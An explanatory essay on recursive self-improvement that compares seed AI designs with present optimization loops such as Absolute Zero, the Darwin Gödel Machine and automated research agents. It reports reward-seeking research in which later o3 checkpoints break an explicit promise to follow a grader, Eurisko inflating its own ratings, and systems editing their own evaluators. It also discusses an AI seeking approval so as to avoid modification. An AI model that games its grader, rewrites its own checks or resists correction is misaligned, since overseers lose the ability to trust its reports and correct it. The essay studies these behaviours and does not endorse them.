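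Later systems can modify more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a 2026 successor called Hyperagents makes even the procedure for modifying the agent editable, which improves its performance across several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other related systems. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure defined over a clade (an agent and all its descendants), because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent descendants.

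Hyperagents comes closest to the seed AI of the early texts because its system can improve how it improves itself. But being able to edit the procedure for making changes does not mean the system can edit the standard for judging them. Someone has to decide what counts as good performance in each domain before the system can be said to perform better in several.

### A model that sets its own exercises

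Absolute Zero, a training method from May 2025, appears to leave more of the objective to the model. Researchers usually train a language model to reason by giving it problems that people have collected. Here the model invents the problems and then tries to solve them. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whatever is missing, such as the program's output or an input that would produce a given output. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer.

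The designers fixed two reward rules. As a solver, the model earns a reward for a correct answer. As a proposer, it earns a reward that depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward for proposing = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

reward for proposing = 0, if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem. A problem it solves twice earns the proposer 0.75, one it solves six times earns 0.25, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. The rule therefore pushes the model to propose problems that are hard but solvable, and these get harder as it improves. In the original experiments, a seven-billion-parameter coding model gained about ten percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests, without training on any problems that people had written for the purpose.

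Absolute Zero changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the tasks it learns from. It cannot change the rule that makes one task more rewarding than another, or the interpreter that checks the answers. It therefore chooses only its instrumental objectives, much as a chess student can choose which endgames to practice while still trying to win.

### The research agents of 2026

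By 2026, AI agents were doing a substantial part of the work of building new models. Their largest successes came on tasks where results could be measured numerically. In March, The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reported that Karpathy, an AI researcher, had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process where objective measures exist, but he expected less from agents in areas that are harder to measure.

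Anthropic gave nine agents a research problem of the measurable kind. A weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, and the aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent and a student trained on correct answers would score 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 means that the student reaches 64.6 percent, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4 percent. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a chat dataset. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents were largely free to choose their methods, but Anthropic chose the problem, partly because it came with a score. Anthropic noted that most alignment research does not.

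Agents have done worse when success is harder to define. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment based on two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote them set out their main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats and carried on.

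Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the experiment shows agents choosing and abandoning instrumental goals throughout, though they chose badly, while people set the question and judged the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed account of such agents at work inside a company. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the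 improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

These figures cover tasks that a person had already decided were worth doing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), discussing an earlier report from September, described people at OpenAI setting priorities, assessing results and deciding whether to develop or deploy a system. Agents were taking on longer and more complex work but rarely did high-level planning. People also have to check the agents' work, because assignments that look finished may contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reported.

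The division of labor between people and AI is shifting, at least for ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

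An agent that contributes an idea for a better model affects how people pursue their objective, but it does not choose that objective. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding covers only disclosed systems, and AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated.

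### Why a training objective is not yet a goal

People wrote the outer score for every system described so far, but that score is not necessarily the system's terminal goal. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score determines which versions of a program survive, but it is not used to train the language model that proposes the changes. A research agent receives its task as an instruction, which it may follow for many different reasons. Even when the score is used to train the model, as in Absolute Zero, training only makes high-scoring behavior more likely and does not itself make the score the model's goal.

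Training can reward one thing and teach another, as it did with the AI that collected useless keys. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was supposed to find pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognize which hospital had taken them. A model can also earn high rewards consistently without having any internal concept of reward.

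Alternatively, the model may learn to pursue the reward itself. Suppose two chess programs train with the same automatic scorekeeper, but one aims to win and the other aims for whatever the scorekeeper will record as a win. As long as the scorekeeper is accurate, they play the same moves and get the same rewards, so training doesn't favor either one. They would play differently only if they came to believe that the scorekeeper had started counting stalemates as wins.

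Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this kind of belief change to tell such models apart. They trained two copies of a language model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's answers) rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The model is a "reward-seeker" to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

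They could have described the grader in the prompt instead, but a capable model might not have treated the description as true, or might have recognized a test and given the answer the testers seemed to want.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

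| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader in both cases, against what it believed the company's leadership wanted, and often stated this choice in its written reasoning. The same trend was weaker in an average over 14 coding evaluations, where the researchers instilled beliefs about harmless matters such as a preference for double quotation marks. Beliefs about people's preferences did not gain influence in the same way during training. Deliberately training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

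So reinforcement learning can produce something closer to a goal the model itself holds, and that goal may be the grader's approval instead of what the grader was supposed to measure. These results do not show that every trained model seeks reward. The o3 versions were unfinished, and a model may seek reward in programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. The method measures how much a model's belief about the grader influences its behavior, which is weaker evidence than finding a goal inside the model.

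It also leaves open whether approval is a terminal goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake. Or it might seek approval to avoid modification and so protect some other goal, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of model, because both do what they think the grader rewards while it is watching. The second kind would have no reason to keep seeking approval once the grader could no longer affect anything the model cared about.

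## Where to draw the line between an optimization loop and a seed AI

Whether a system has a goal is separate from whether it can rewrite itself, and writers on self-improvement disagree about which of these matters. A model that seeks its grader's approval may have a goal of its own, but its developers decide how to retrain it. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code, but nobody has shown that they aim to raise the benchmark score used to select among them.

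### What published definitions require

AI companies do not agree on what recursive self-improvement is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others count only AI that improves models fully autonomously. The broader definition already covers ordinary practice, because researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the narrower definition, which requires an AI to design and develop its own successor without help.

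Anthropic thinks the main thing its models still lack is judgment in choosing goals. Its examples show that it means instrumental goals rather than self-chosen objectives. A new employee repairs a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why a network slows under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. The senior employee has much more freedom than the new one, but still chooses means to the company's ends.

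Under Yang's similar test, a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction from people. Schlak reported that Yang also thinks such a system must be able to judge its own results, or it may stall after one round. Recursive Superintelligence, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, wants to build an AI that poses its own research questions. A machine could meet any of these standards without choosing a terminal goal.

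Other definitions concern how a system improves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires a closed loop in which a system proposes a change to itself, evaluates it, keeps it if it works, and then takes part in the next cycle in its modified form. The survey treats systems that evolve programs under fixed outer rules as precursors. Fortune (2026) similarly judged that Karpathy's experiment was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was not refining its own training setup. On a five-level scale described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, only systems that can improve how they improve reach the top level. In the same article, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology, set a harder test, under which a system would also have to enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

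One definition of seed AI requires the machine to become smarter while keeping its original purpose, rather than choosing new goals. A version of the LessWrong wiki entry on seed AI lists, among the abilities that earlier approaches lack, a seed AI's ability to understand its own utility function and so preserve it.

These statements and the early texts suggest five places to draw the line. A seed AI might be a system that chooses its terminal goals, devises its own measures of progress, judges changes to itself by a goal it holds, could alter its goal but prefers not to, or rewrites its core algorithm.

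### Choosing terminal goals

An optimization loop with a fixed score can keep working on a question that is no longer worth answering, even if it is stable, produces varied ideas and measures its results honestly. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improvement research, called this weakness "frame lock-in". Noticing it requires judging the question by criteria other than the loop's own. A machine that could choose its own goals might avoid frame lock-in, because it would not be stuck with the question it started with.

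A machine can abandon a bad question without changing its terminal goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease has good reason to drop a line of research that has stopped helping patients, because its terminal goal gives it a standard outside the research by which to judge it.

Omohundro's agent is the hardest case to classify. It may redesign nearly everything about itself except its terminal goal, which it refuses to change. If a seed AI must choose its own terminal goals, this agent and the Gödel machine are only optimization loops.

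Drawing the line at whether a system changes its own goals would also include systems that nobody would call seed AIs. For example, a short program could pick a board game at random every Monday and spend the week training itself to play it. No person chooses the program's goals, and it changes them more freely than Omohundro's agent would, but it is still an optimization loop with a random number generator attached.

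### Devising its own measures of progress

Perhaps a seed AI differs from an optimization loop because it can replace a bad measure of progress. Suppose a loop improves a chess program by testing each version on 1,000 puzzles. The current version solves 70 percent of them and wins half its games. A new version solves 90 percent but wins only 45 percent of its games, because it has learned to look for brilliant sacrifices that are seldom available in real games. The loop installs the new version because it compares only puzzle scores. An agent with the terminal goal of winning, if it could see both sets of results, would keep the old version and stop relying on the puzzles, without changing that goal.

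The agent would have another reason for suspicion even if the puzzles were a fair test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated what happens when a loop tries changes that make no difference. Each measured score is partly luck, and the loop accepts a version whenever its score beats the best so far. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the loop accepts on average about four of 99 useless changes, and its score rises by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, the benchmark shows a gain of about five points, although the program is no better and its average gain on fresh puzzles would be zero.

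A system built at Amazon has already done something like what the chess agent does. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter language model over several weeks. In each round, eight AI agents started from the same human-checked code and tried different changes to the data and training methods. Another agent then rewrote the search policy for the next round. The system used an internal development score as a guide and entered its models in a public competition, which ranked them on a leaderboard.

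| Round | What the system mainly tried | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The original code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combinations of the early improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the development score, especially on equation problems | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Changes that should carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

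In the third round, the development score rose by nine points but the leaderboard score rose by only one. The system then stopped prompting its agents to raise the development score and began prompting them for changes that might lower it but improve the leaderboard score, such as giving less weight to overrepresented kinds of problem. Its final model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

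Shi and colleagues saw this as a loop discovering that its own way of measuring progress had become misleading. The evidence for that reading is modest. It comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated, and the leaderboard score rose by only one point after the change of policy. The policy-writing agent did work out for itself that the development score had gone wrong, but the designers had already instructed it, in rules it could not edit, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for gaps between the two scores.

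An ordinary optimization loop can replace one score to better serve another, which counts against defining a seed AI as a system that makes its own measures of success. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović, et al., 2026) introduced a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that does this routinely. The system evolves AI reviewers alongside the agents whose work they grade. A new reviewer normally replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples whose correct grades come from people or objective tests.

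Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changed its own evaluator, grading rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 studies reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. Without such a reference, a system's score may rise only because the grading has become easier.

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggested that people might ask each new AI to refine the current definition of "better". He thought the AIs might turn out quite different after a few generations. They could have better measures of the same terminal goals or different terminal goals, depending on what standard, if any, each AI used to judge a proposed definition.

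### Judging changes by a goal of its own

The chess loop could have behaved exactly like the agent if its operators had set it to favor game results over puzzle results. The two would differ if someone changed the top score to reward losing. The loop would begin breeding versions that lose, whereas Omohundro's agent would try to prevent the change because it would lead to fewer wins.

The essential difference is whether the system's response depends on the source of the change, rather than whether it resists. The AI that Yudkowsky designed in 2001 might accept the change if its programmers meant it, but not if an accident caused it. The loop would optimize for the new score in either case.

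This line has the advantage of fitting all the early views about terminal goals. A machine may judge changes to itself by a goal it intends to keep, by a standard for correcting its goals, or by the aim of finding out what is worth doing. In each case, the machine has an internal reason to accept one change and reject another. In an optimization loop, an outside score can determine which changes are kept, even if none of the competing programs uses that score.

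A seed AI needs more than a goal by which to judge changes to itself. A chess program might adjust one number in its search routine whenever it calculated that the change would win more games. It would be judging changes by its own goal, but it could never redesign itself.

A harder case is a future version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose agents redesign every part of themselves, including the language model, with each agent better at redesigning than the last. They do this because they are instructed to, and an outside test determines which agents continue. They would fit Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of seed AI, which does not mention goals. Omohundro would probably argue that such capable agents would find and repair their inconsistencies until they behaved as though they had a utility function. Even if they did, that function might have little to do with the test.

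It is also hard to show that a system has a goal of this kind. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 found that beliefs about the grader increasingly influenced the model's behavior, but this does not show that the model would judge a rewrite of itself by the same preference.

### Being able to change the goal and declining to

Today's optimization loops mostly keep the evaluator outside the system's control. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Philipp Schmid wrote that this is why an agent can currently search freely. He thought the missing step was a system that could make its own evaluator stricter and still be unable to game it.

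Locking a system's evaluator doesn't show what the system would do if the lock failed. Eurisko inflated its own ratings until Lenat put some of the code out of its reach. The Gödel machine, in contrast, may rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the rewrite serves the function it already has. Yampolskiy cites a similar distinction by the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who called a system's autonomy "bounded" if the system cannot modify some of its own elements. On this view, a seed AI keeps its objective because it prefers to, rather than because it has to, as an optimization loop does.

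Locking an agent's utility function may change very little. Suppose engineers store the utility function of Omohundro's agent on a chip that it cannot alter. The agent would still redesign the rest of itself and judge every change by that function, which it would have left alone in most circumstances anyway. It would be strange if adding the chip turned a seed AI into an optimization loop.

A system might also leave its evaluator alone because it has not found the evaluator or keeps failing to edit it, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preference. The line also excludes the 1998 design, which was supposed to replace its interim goals once it knew better. Whether a system can reach its own evaluator matters for keeping it safe, but does not settle whether it is a seed AI.

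### Rewriting the core algorithm

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen objected to using the term for any AI that automates AI research. In 2008, Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it thinks with. Such an AI might notice that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. An AI researcher built from a neural network might notice the same fault but not know which of its billions of numbers to change. It would have to curate data, adjust settings and run experiments, much as human researchers do.

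Lermen thought direct self-editing gives fast feedback and makes a sudden leap in ability very likely, while automated research is slower and may derail. He also thought a machine that can read its own algorithm probably knows how its preferences are encoded, so it has a better chance of preserving them. Automated researchers would have the same trouble as people in giving a successor the right goals, and those goals might drift further with each generation. He expected people to lose control by default on either route, and thought automated researchers might eventually discover designs that an AI could read and edit directly.

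Most current systems fall well short of this line. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so it does not improve along with the system.

A system that rewrites its core is a seed AI only if the rewrites also make it better at finding further improvements. Yampolskiy's compiler, for example, can rewrite all of its own code and still stop getting faster after a few passes. Improvement in this ability is hard to measure. Suppose an early version of a system gains 0.1 points from a round of self-improvement and a later version gains 0.8. The later version may be a better improver, or it may have reached a state in which any improver, including the early version, would have gained 0.8.

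To separate these explanations, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommended giving the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget. MetaRSI's developers did this, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to its copy, while the original added 4.9. But only four of the 26 studies in the census that claimed a better improver reported such a test.

The more serious objection to Lermen's line is that a machine can set off the process Good described without editing itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together, provided each cycle increases the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the "self" in "self-improvement" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. According to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, the important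 conclusion was always that sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave people far behind, not that we should expect a seed AI.

These are good reasons to use "recursive self-improvement" broadly, especially when discussing danger, but weaker reasons to call a whole research company a seed AI. Yudkowsky introduced "seed AI" to mean a program that understands and rewrites itself, and a term with only that meaning is still useful.

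The core of a modern system is harder to identify. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around a frozen language model, while Absolute Zero changes the model's weights but not the method that trains them. Each arguably changes something central, but neither changes everything that makes it improve.

### The candidate lines applied

The table applies each line to the early designs and to the working systems.

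| System | Chooses its terminal goals | Judges changes by its own goal | Devises its own measures or tasks | Could change its goal and evaluator but prefers not to | Rewrites its core algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 1998 design | Partly: it discovers them | Yes | Yes | No: it expects to replace its interim goals | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's 2001 design | Partly: it corrects their content | Yes | Yes | Partly: it keeps the standard and lets the content change | Yes |
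| Yudkowsky's 2004 design | Partly: it works out what people would want | Yes | Yes | Partly: it keeps its procedure until people would want another | Yes |
| Omohundro's agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| Gödel machine | No | Yes, by proof | Yes | Yes, apart from a few protected records | Yes |
| Eurisko | No | No sign of it | Yes | No: it corrupted its ratings | Partly: its heuristics and small pieces of code |
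| AlphaEvolve | No | No sign of it | No: the user writes the evaluator | No: the evaluator is out of reach | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | No sign of it | Partly: it chooses which features to add | No: the benchmark is out of reach | Partly: its code but not its language model |
| Absolute Zero | No | No sign of it | Partly: it invents its exercises | No: the reward rule is out of reach | Partly: its weights but not its training method |

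The comparison makes the early designs look better than it should, because nobody has built any of them. A "yes" in their rows means that the design or theory calls for the property, while the rows for working systems are based on what people have observed.

Whether a system chooses its own terminal goals is a poor way to separate a seed AI from an optimization loop. No system in the table does so without qualification, and two of the clearest examples of a self-rewriting machine don't do it at all. Whether a system devises measures or tasks is also a poor test, since Eurisko did that more than forty years ago.

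The clearest difference between the early designs and the working systems is whether the system judges changes by its own goal. Whether it rewrites its core algorithm separates them almost as well, though several cases are partial. A system might meet one criterion long before the other. A reward-seeking language model, for example, may already be close to judging changes by its own goal without rewriting any of its own code. The 1999 definition requires only that a seed AI rewrite its core algorithm, with each rewrite leaving it better able to make the next. The main difference in how a seed AI and an optimization loop relate to their objectives is that the seed AI of the later texts itself uses the objective as its reason for accepting or rejecting a change.

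### What the phrase "self-chosen objectives" gets right

"Self-chosen" is a reasonable shorthand for the terminal goal in the 1998 design. The machine was supposed to discover that goal rather than choose it, but no person had chosen it for the machine.

For the later designs, the phrase is accurate if "objectives" means instrumental criteria. Omohundro's agent would set its own subgoals, decide what to measure, and throw out any measure that stopped helping. In the 2001 and 2004 designs, the machine would also correct the content of its terminal goals, but by a standard it had not chosen.

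Used this way, the phrase marks a difference of degree, though possibly a very large one. Absolute Zero invents coding exercises under a single reward rule, whereas a seed AI would choose which abilities to improve, which experiments to run, and when to abandon a whole approach.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are gaining this kind of judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test favors the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. All the choices were also about how to reach a result the researcher already wanted.
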